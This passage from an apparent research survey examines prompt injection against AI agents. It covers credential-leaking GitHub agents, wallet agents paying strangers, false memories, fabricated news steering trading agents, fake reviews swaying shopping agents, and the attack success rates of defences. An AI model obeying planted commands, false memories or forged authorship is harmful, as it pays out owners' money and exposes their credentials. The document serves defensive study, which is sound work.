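| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Anyone on X | A public request for money | Its whole wallet | Token transfer | Apparent error by the agent | Tokens valued at $250,000 | Cap on each transfer |
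| Claude Code Security Review, April 2026 | Anyone who could open a pull request | A new pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Public comment or log | Demonstration | None | Credentials kept where the agent can't read them |
| Gemini CLI Action, April 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | A new issue or comment | Gemini key | Public comment | Demonstration | None | Key kept where the agent can't read it |
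| Copilot agent, April 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | A person assigning the issue | Four credentials | Public pull request | Demonstration | None | Credentials kept where the agent can't read them |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Anyone on X | A public post | Payments from Grok's wallet | Token transfer | Attack | $150,000 to $200,000, of which 80 per cent came back | Code that ignores orders in Grok's replies |
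| Claude Code's GitHub action, June 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | A new issue | Credentials that could lead to control of the code | Public issue or run summary | Demonstration | None | No agent runs started by strangers |
| GitLost, July 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | Automatic assignment of the issue | Read access to private repositories | Public comment | Demonstration | None | No access to private repositories |
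| Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, August 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | Workflows in the vendors' own repositories | Workflow secrets or a more privileged second run | Several routes | Demonstration | None reported | Separate jobs, with no secrets in the one that reads issues |

Willison's three conditions describe the leaks well, but a wallet agent is at risk if it just reads strangers' text and can make payments. Nothing private has to leak, because the payment itself is the harm. A developer who checks a payment agent against the three conditions might wrongly conclude that it is safe because it reads only public data.

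Another pattern is easier to miss. In the Cline, Codex and Grok cases, a component with little authority produced something that a more powerful component trusted. Cline's agent could not publish anything, and Grok did not sign the payment. Someone reviewing either one alone might have found little to worry about. Meged draws a similar lesson from all three August disclosures and urges security teams to trace every label such as "safe" or "pre-approved" to the places where later components rely on it. The same applies to labels that show who wrote something. Before Anthropic's fix, an attacker with a stolen token could rewrite an issue that a trusted person had opened, and the agent would still treat it as that person's request. (Forged authorship inside a single agent's context is a separate problem, which "Experiments with false information and forged authorship" covers.)

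People were involved at the start of some of these chains, but their involvement gave little protection. The owner who asked the connector to review issues and the person who assigned an issue to Copilot both made ordinary requests without knowing what the agent was about to read. Approval is more useful just before the agent publishes or pays, when a person can check a specific action. None of the published accounts describes a person approving that last step.

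Nearly every control in the last column takes authority away from the agent or puts a fixed rule in front of it, and none relies on a model to recognise hostile text. But an agent without access to private repositories can't answer a question that depends on them, and a project that keeps strangers from starting its agent must sort their issues some other way. The column was also written with hindsight, and a control that would have stopped one known chain might only have sent the attacker looking for another, as Meged did each time Anthropic fixed a flaw. Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach is the best protection against that, because an attacker who finds a new trick still can't steal it.

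### What case reports can't show

Only two of the eleven rows are attacks with victims, but the table is a poor guide to how many such attacks there have been. A thief who copies a project's key for a language model may leave no trace except a larger bill. Cline's attacker renamed the hostile issue after closing it, and it later disappeared from GitHub. Without a public archive and an investigator who knew what to look for, the theft might have gone unexplained. RyotaK says that other people had exploited variants of the unsafe set-up before June and names Cline as one example, so there may be other victims.

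Bug bounties influence what researchers look for. The demonstrations all concern GitHub and products from four large developers: GitHub, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Guan expects the same weakness in agents connected to workplace chat, email and other issue trackers, but the published cases don't include any. A vendor's bounty programme normally pays for flaws in the vendor's product, which gives researchers little reason to examine the thousands of projects that may have set it up unsafely. The payments also match severity poorly. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 and $4,800 for a set of flaws it rated 7.8. These figures seem to support RyotaK's complaint that researchers have too little incentive to study attacks of this kind.

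Several of the people who found these flaws work for companies that sell AI security, so their disclosures are also advertising. Vendors' fixes support most of the findings, but the commercial interest favours dramatic results over reports that an agent resisted an attack.

As a result, the cases give almost no idea of how often attacks fail. Noma does report that the model refused the first wording of the attack. Khan says that every test succeeded but not how many tests there were. An attacker who can practise on a copy may also fail many times before the one attempt that anyone sees.

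*What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports a rare count of attempts, from a campaign on 1 September 2026 that targeted conventional workflow scripts rather than AI agents. The security company Radware found at least 83 hostile issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes. Radware found evidence that the planted commands ran in two cases, or about one post in 40. The rate for agents that read issues could be quite different, and measuring it requires experiments that record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

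## Experiments with planted instructions, and defences that filter what is read

Researchers can use experiments to count the failed attacks that case reports miss. They give an agent a harmless task, such as paying a bill, and plant a command in a record the agent has to read. After many runs, they calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. They should also measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent still completes with a defence in place, because an agent that refuses all work would resist every attack.

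*AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, describes the usual design of these experiments. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. A program then inspects the state of the test environment or the agent's tool calls to check whether the agent reached the attacker's goal. Some tests also use a language model to judge goals that a program can't check.

Most published attack success rates come from testing a fixed set of attack texts, unchanged, against every model and defence. Real attackers can reword a text that fails. According to *AutoPI*, tests with adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned reassuring results from fixed sets. A fixed set is still a fair way to compare two models, but a low success rate for its attacks is weak evidence of safety.

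### False memories in wallet agents

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the main early experiment on agents with wallets. The researchers began with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then posted a public reply asking it for 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers had set up the agent themselves, so the demonstration had no victims.

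Marking replies as untrusted data stopped that attack, but the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS kept one conversation history for all users and apps and fed it back into the context, so a stranger's request for money could look like another payment of the same kind. In another demonstration, a false record planted through the chat service Discord redirected a payment that a different user requested on X.

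To measure this more widely, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with over 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attack cases. The tasks include transferring tokens, trading and voting in online organisations. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same core text planted either in data the agent fetched during the task or in its memory of earlier work.

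False memories were more effective than commands in fetched data against all four models, even though the researchers had worded those commands more persuasively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never obeyed commands in fetched data, but false memories succeeded in 55.1 per cent of cases even against the strongest model. Telling the agent to be cautious, or to ask the user before any transaction, greatly reduced attacks through fetched data but helped much less against false memories.

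However, the researchers wrote the false entries directly into the memory, so the 55.1 per cent is the chance that a false memory works once it is there. If a stranger could plant one in a tenth of attempts, the overall rate would be about 5.5 per cent. Planting one is easy when an agent stores whatever strangers write to it, and much harder when it keeps a separate memory for each user.

All four models are now several generations old. Newer models resist commands in fetched text far better, but developers' published results mostly cover text an agent reads during a task. There appears to be no comparable figure for false memories in current models, so it is risky to assume that this problem has shrunk at the same pace.

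### Live accounts and a real wallet

Most benchmarks simulate the agent's surroundings. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) instead tested OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, with working test accounts for email and three chat services, a live browser and a Solana wallet holding a small balance. The 169 attack cases had five aims, including sending cryptocurrency, disabling the firewall and forwarding private emails. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's aim. The researchers confirmed this where possible from evidence such as transaction records.

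The last row below leaves out the group chats and follows from the other figures:

| Where the text was planted | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
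| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chats | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Every attack through a group chat worked on every model, at least partly because OpenClaw's code gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as requests from the user. Results from tools had a separate label. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, the software had moved the attacker's text from the untrusted data *U* to the instructions *I*. A better model would help little, but a developer can fix the problem by changing the label. Anyone building an agent that answers public posts should check how its software labels them.

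The group chats also distort the totals. They account for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, so its overall attack success rate of 10.7 per cent mostly reflects how many chat cases the researchers included.

Of these sources, public tutorial posts come closest to a field anyone can write in, and four of the five models never obeyed commands in them. This is encouraging, but the researchers used ten prepared templates and did not adapt them to each model. The results for links to code repositories look alarming, though four cases are too few for a reliable rate. None of the cases used an issue tracker.

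Zhao and colleagues then tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex. One layer searched incoming text for suspicious patterns, and a second applied fixed rules to each tool call, allowing it, blocking it or holding it for a person to review. No attack succeeded. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

This is a good result for a simple system, but the researchers wrote some of the rules for the same resources that the attacks targeted, and they caution against treating the system as general protection. They also tested the two layers only together. The second layer could have stopped nearly all the attacks, in which case the result is little evidence about whether filtering what an agent reads works. The figure of zero is also correct only if the person reviewing a held call would refuse it.

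### Three defences on the reading side

Marking, the easiest defence to add, means labelling outside text as data and warning the model not to obey it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, covers 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. Strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence it compared, but the effect on utility varied from model to model, so developers need to measure that effect on their own agents.

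Developers can train the model itself to resist planted commands by giving it many tasks that contain them and rewarding it for completing the user's task anyway. Patlan and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a freely available model, using 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. The number of successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 (85.1 per cent) to 2 (1.7 per cent). The agent also did its job properly under attack more often, in 85.1 per cent of cases rather than 44.6. However, the tasks had only a single step, the attacks resembled those in the training data, and the researchers did not try to design new attacks against the trained model.

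OpenAI does something similar on a much larger scale. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that customers can't use GPT-Red's skill at attacking. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continues this approach.

Classifiers, which may be small models or lists of patterns, screen text before the agent acts on it. They can block a text, remove part of it or raise an alarm. *INFUSE* finds that classifiers built to catch harmful chat messages work poorly on text planted in an agent's data. One likely reason is that planted commands are often for ordinary actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, which are harmful only because the wrong person requested them.

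Classifiers also raise false alarms, which matter more when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged one clean page in 1,000 would raise about 124 false alarms for each real case. An agent that blocked every flagged page would lose many clean ones, while asking the user each time would soon lead them to approve pages without checking.

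Anthropic reduces the disruption from false alarms in Claude Fable 5.1. When a blocking classifier raises an alarm, the product can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose page was wrongly flagged still gets an answer. Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 include this fallback, so they measure the whole product rather than the model alone.

### When the attacker adapts

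*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) showed that defences that stop most fixed attacks can still fail when attackers adapt. It tested 12 published defences, including marking, training and classifiers. Some were designed to stop planted commands, and others to stop users from getting around a model's safety training. The original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

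The figures from a public competition look much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, in tasks involving tools, coding and computer use. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which helped them, but they had to meet concealment criteria as well as get the agent to do harm, which made success harder.

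These two results are compatible because they measure different things. The competition's figure is the share of all attempts that worked. Its participants made about 580 attempts each and averaged 19 successes. *The Attacker Moves Second* counts a test case as broken if the attacker finds a working text, however many attempts that takes. The second measure matters more for protecting a wallet, because a thief needs only one success.

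In the competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Keeping an agent's model secret therefore gives little protection, because an attacker can develop attacks on the most resistant model and use them against the agent.

Resistance depended more on the model's family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability. *INFUSE* also finds that a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Training is therefore the most promising of the three defences, but a more capable model still needs to be tested for how well it resists attacks.

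### What developers report about their own models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Each row below compares two models from the same developer on the same kind of test. The rows use different attacks and measures, so figures aren't comparable across rows.

| Test | What the figure measures | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
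| OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Share of attempts that succeed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, reported by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, reported by Anthropic | At least one success in 15 tries | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Anthropic's computer-use test, extended thinking | Success on a single try | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
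| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.6: 7.43% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the third from The Decoder's report on Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the rest from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. Gray Swan is a security company that runs public contests in which people attack AI agents. Its test for OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, including attempts to steal data and make unauthorised payments.

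Every row shows a large improvement, and the change between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview took only about two months. But the gains are smaller on attacks developed outside the company. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own test, which uses GPT-Red, and about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. Allowing for the 15 tries barely changes the Gray Swan figure. OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it used in its own test, which probably explains part of the difference. The Gray Swan figure seems the better guide to what a stranger could do, although that set of attacks is also fixed and dates from months before Astra's release.

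The difference between Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent is only suggestive. Both figures come from Gray Swan and allow 15 tries, but the two companies may have used different selections of attacks, and each applied its own safeguards. Comparisons within a company are safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, yet attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly more often, at 2.8 per cent. OpenAI's results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, the most capable version, and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the least capable.

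Results for Opus 4.6 varied widely between tests. The attack success rate was zero on the public tutorial posts in LivePI and 80.41 per cent on Anthropic's own browser test without safeguards. In a coding environment, VentureBeat reports, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. In a later coding test, also reported by VentureBeat, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. That test used an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, so the higher rate than in Opus 4.6's coding test doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model.

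Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Real attackers look for scenarios that testers left out, so the rate may be higher than that.

One of OpenAI's tests closely resembles a field that anyone can write to. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate of how often such behaviour happens in normal use.

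These rates also leave out the agent's own mistakes. In a separate set of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of cases. Telling it when to ask the user for approval reduced this to 4.3 per cent. For an agent that handles money, errors like these may be a bigger risk than the 0.21 per cent in the table.

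### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A low rate per attempt offers limited protection if a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. At Astra's 0.21 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 attempts, and at Sol's 3.77 per cent after about 18. *AgentCanary* (2026), another agent benchmark, notes that in ordinary use, too, even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents interact more often.

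Real attempts are not independent, and in published figures the success rate rises more slowly with repeated tries than it would if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one try, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100.

| Tries | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Formula if 37% of scenarios never fail |
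|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The simple formula is nearly right for ten tries but badly wrong for 100, probably because 4.7 per cent is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose attacks always fail in 37 per cent of scenarios and succeed on 7.5 per cent of tries in the others. The average for one try is still 4.7 per cent, but the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds can never exceed 63 per cent. The 37 per cent was chosen to match the figure for 100 tries, so only the figure for ten tests this explanation, and it fits well. Other mixtures would fit too, including some in which the rate keeps rising slowly after 100 tries.

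Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when it operates a desktop computer. A single attack attempt succeeds 17.8 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 98 per cent within 20 attempts, but VentureBeat reports 78.6 per cent after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent. Safeguards that stop most single attempts may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who keeps trying.

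For any mixture of scenarios with fixed success rates, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit on the average risk. But an individual owner has one particular agent doing one particular job, and if that job is one of the weak scenarios, the risk grows faster than the average suggests.

Learning from failure has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees how an agent responded can improve the next attempt, which raises *p*. A failed attempt can also help the defender, but only if somebody notices it. *INFUSE* finds that models rarely refuse planted commands explicitly. An agent that silently ignores 300 hostile memos gives its owner no warning about the next one, unless separate software logs what the agent read.

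Attacks on agents that share a model are also correlated. One hostile token name could reach all of them and cause losses at the same time, which would be much harder for an insurer or a wallet company to absorb than the same number of unrelated thefts.

### What fees and rate limits change

As with address poisoning, an attacker's average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working. With SOL at $100, Solana's base fee is a twentieth of a cent, so at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would spend about 50 cents on memos per success. To make a $500 theft unprofitable at that rate, each memo would have to cost more than 50 cents, a thousand times the base fee. If the agent could pay out no more than $5 in total, half a cent per memo would be enough.

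An agent's owner can't change the network's fee but can set a minimum payment for a memo to be read. For example, ordinary code could pass a memo to the model only if the payment carrying it was worth at least $1. A thousand attempts would then cost the attacker $1,000, most of which would go to the owner. This would suit a business that receives invoice payments, but not a project that wants bug reports from volunteers.

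Rate limits reduce *n* instead. A limit on each account achieves little where accounts are free, because the attacker can open more. The limit therefore has to apply to the agent's total reading. If the agent read 20 items from strangers a day and each attack had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who wrote every item would need about 35 days for an even chance of succeeding at least once. During that time the agent would read no messages from honest users, which would be a nuisance but also an obvious sign of the attack.

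Fees and rate limits don't restrict practice on a copy, such as Khan's copy of Cline's repository. An attacker can fail hundreds of times there, paying only to run the model, and then post only the text that worked. These measures therefore work best against attackers who can't reproduce the agent, for instance because its standing instructions and tools are private. If an agent's set-up is public, it is safer to assume that the first hostile message it reads has already worked on a copy.

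## Experiments with false information and forged authorship

Planted text can steer an agent without containing any command. In tests by Wang and Saxena, planted commands changed a trading agent's decision in 14 per cent of runs, while fabricated news and other false information changed it in 62 per cent. The tests covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions.

### Fabricated news and a trading agent

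The main test agent was 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, the model received price data, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices), the agent's current holding and a block of news. Its instructions were to follow market trends and return an order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added a planted item and ran the agent ten more times. In 150 repeat runs without a planted item, the decision never changed, so chance doesn't explain the results.

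| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| An invented set of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion has shifted | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All planted commands | 13.8% |

Two details of the design affect the comparison, though the gap between false information and commands remains large after adjusting for either. A quarter of the command attacks tried to misuse tools, but this agent had none. Excluding those attacks, the rate for commands is 16.2 per cent. The "selected evidence" items also included an instruction to decide on the chosen indicators alone, which is a kind of command. Excluding these items raises the rate for false information to about 64 per cent.

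The 62 per cent measures how much one stranger's post influences the agent rather than how often the agent makes a mistake, because a true report would also count as a success. In a separate test with 22 kinds of invented event, 474 of the 543 changed decisions (87 per cent) went in the direction the attacker wanted.

An attacker who changes an agent's trades can make or lose money for the account's owner, depending on how prices move. When Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, repeated false good news left a $10,000 account $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost the account $309 on average.

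### What made a false report work

Two false reports worked in every run on all 15 stocks. One was about the arrest of a chief executive, and the other was about the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. When Wang and Saxena removed either the apparent source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim was the same. They conclude that the agent responded more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim. They tested each wording of the arrest report in only five runs, all on one stock.

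Even if this pattern holds generally, it is of little use for filtering. Genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that removed text with those features would hide real events from the agent.

The agent checked claims against the data it had. Invented indicators changed 91 per cent of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. The agent could not check a report of an arrest against the price data. News about the wrong company changed only 7 per cent of its decisions.

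The attacks' success rate varied more by stock than by technique, from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon, so a developer who tests only a few stocks could get a badly misleading result. In a test on five stocks, switching the agent from an aggressive trading mode to a cautious one reduced the average success rate from 70 per cent to 28 per cent. In the cautious mode, no attack worked on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but 70 per cent still worked on the two it would have bought. Including as many as 240 other headlines made no difference to the strongest attack, but those headlines were general market news and none contradicted the false report. Accurate coverage of the same company might have protected the agent better.

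### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards. Wang and Saxena chose it because people who trade on news need fast, cheap decisions, but they also tried five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models:

| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false event (two attacks) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A claim that opinion has shifted | 53% | 33% | 40% |
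| Invented indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o ignored false information that conflicted with the rest of its data, but acted on nearly every false event. GPT-5 did not act on false events about the two stocks it didn't own, but often reversed its position in the three it owned. Its overall rate was no better than GPT-4o's. With only five stocks and three runs of each attack, small differences in this table mean little.

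How the researchers presented a false item could matter more than which model read it. In most of these tests, they put the item in a block explicitly marked as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the news, they changed its decision in 46 per cent of trials. For three other small models, the rates were between 60 and 72 per cent. Tests with only marked items would have wrongly suggested that Sonnet was immune.

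*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), published a month earlier, covers three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares in a company and had to decide what to do with them. When the news included an unsourced report that the US markets regulator was investigating the company, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two sold in every case. They nearly always sold the whole holding.

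This result fits poorly with the finding that a report fails without a source. Mentioning a regulator may have been enough to make the report credible, or GPT-4o-mini may have been unusually sensitive to wording. Either way, a false report without a source can still do harm. All three models are cheaper versions, so the study doesn't show how the strongest current models would react.

The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time in response to the fake press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of cases after false reports about the White House in 2013 and an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. Luna almost always held its shares after these two reports, usually explaining that they needed confirmation. After a fake 2022 post about the drug company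 Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97 per cent of cases, DeepSeek in 25 per cent and Luna in none.

Luna's caution is what an owner would want, but it didn't extend to the press release or the regulator story. Gemini's results also show a problem with using famous hoaxes as tests. The White House post originally named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, often pointing out that the post was a known hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 per cent. It seems to have recognised the event rather than judged the claim, which wouldn't help it detect a new hoax.

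### One decider, a vote or a debate

Developers often divide a trading decision among several agents, hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared three layouts on eight stocks, with 200 attack runs for each. The same trading agent placed the final order in every layout.

| Layout | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from the layout's own normal decision |
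|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts reporting to a central decider, then trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts debating as equals, then trader | 74% | 84% |

The central decider compared the false claim with the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a hedged summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another over two rounds until it looked like a consensus. The claim appeared in at least one analyst's or reviewer's output in every run, including those with a central decider. The central decider made the trader less likely to act on the claim but didn't identify it as false.

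The layout with a central decider may also make the trader less likely to act on true reports. Wang and Saxena measured a false-positive rate of about zero for it, but on ordinary news. They did not test whether the central decider would respond to a true report of an arrest, which would look the same as the false one. An owner would need to know whether it does before relying on the 9 per cent figure.

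Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no layout that was safe in all conditions. On 61 trading days in early 2026, they replaced a tenth of the news articles for four stocks and bitcoin with fabricated ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the action changed to the one the attacker had chosen.

| Layout | GPT-4.1, attacker wants a sale | GPT-4.1, attacker wants a purchase | Qwen3, attacker wants a sale | Qwen3, attacker wants a purchase |
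|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three analysts vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Analysts work in sequence | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Central decider | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Voting nearly eliminated false sales with GPT-4.1 but worked poorly against false purchases. On 44.6 per cent of the days an attacker could target, at least one unaffected analyst was already going to vote to buy, so misleading one more was enough for a majority. When the attacker reached two of the three analysts, the success rate for false purchases rose to 68.7 per cent. The last column is less reliable because Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, which left as few as 45 cases to test.

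These results don't contradict the finding that debate worked poorly, because agents that vote separately can't persuade one another. The two studies also differ in which agents saw the false news. Na and colleagues planted it only in the news analyst's material, while Wang and Saxena's analysts all read the same feed. Analysts that work only from market prices can outvote one that has read a fake article, but three analysts that have all read the same fake article can't correct each other. Giving one agent a source that strangers can't write to therefore seems more useful than adding agents.

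An agent can also require a second source for each claim. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents whose trading copied that of the three 2026 models. One fake headline pushed the price down by about 9.6 per cent. When the agents acted only on confirmed news, the price fell by 0.1 per cent, but the simulation assumed that nobody would confirm the fake. When the check failed for half the agents, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 88 per cent of runs.

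Loss and position limits outside the model reduced the average fall to 3.6 per cent, and an automatic halt to new orders after a sharp drop reduced it to 1.1 per cent. With both in place, the market never crashed, even when half the agents accepted the false report. These controls work on prices and holdings, so they don't depend on anyone detecting the false report. Checking where a report came from would have been weaker protection, because the four historical hoaxes came through a hacked news account, a press-release service and accounts that appeared to be verified.

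### Fake reviews, credentials and ratings

A shopping agent has the same difficulty with reviews as a trading agent has with news, because reading them is part of its job. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the manipulation tests, some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, fake reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or planted commands.

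Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the false claims or planted commands. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the false claims, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful planted commands. Planted commands often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

Sellers could win more easily, however, by making the first offer. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and even Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. An agent may therefore look resistant to false advertising partly because it hardly compares offers and takes little account of what they advertise.

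Other tests found agents easier to persuade. *AgentLAB* (2026) placed sales talk in search results and on product pages, and shopping agents then chose options two to three times as expensive. In one example, an agent told to be frugal bought a $49.99 shirt although it had seen one for $13.71. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to ratings, prices, product order and short persuasive messages shifted agents' choices greatly and predictably. Honest sellers use many of the same methods, so a filter for malicious text would be unlikely to block them.

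In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of fake reviews. They asked agents 500 questions seeking recommendations for ten kinds of travel business, such as diving centres and taxi drivers. Each agent read a page on which a quarter of the reviews were fake and favoured an invented company. Some of the fake reviews claimed that competitors were dangerous.

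The researchers also measured how many of the planted texts two commercial filters let through. They multiplied that share by the success rate to estimate how well each attack would work behind a filter:

| Planted text | Company chosen, no filter | Behind ProtectAI's filter | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews inventing a safety hazard | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Commands | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
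| Reviews accusing competitors of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Reviews that only praise the company | 6.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| None | 0.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

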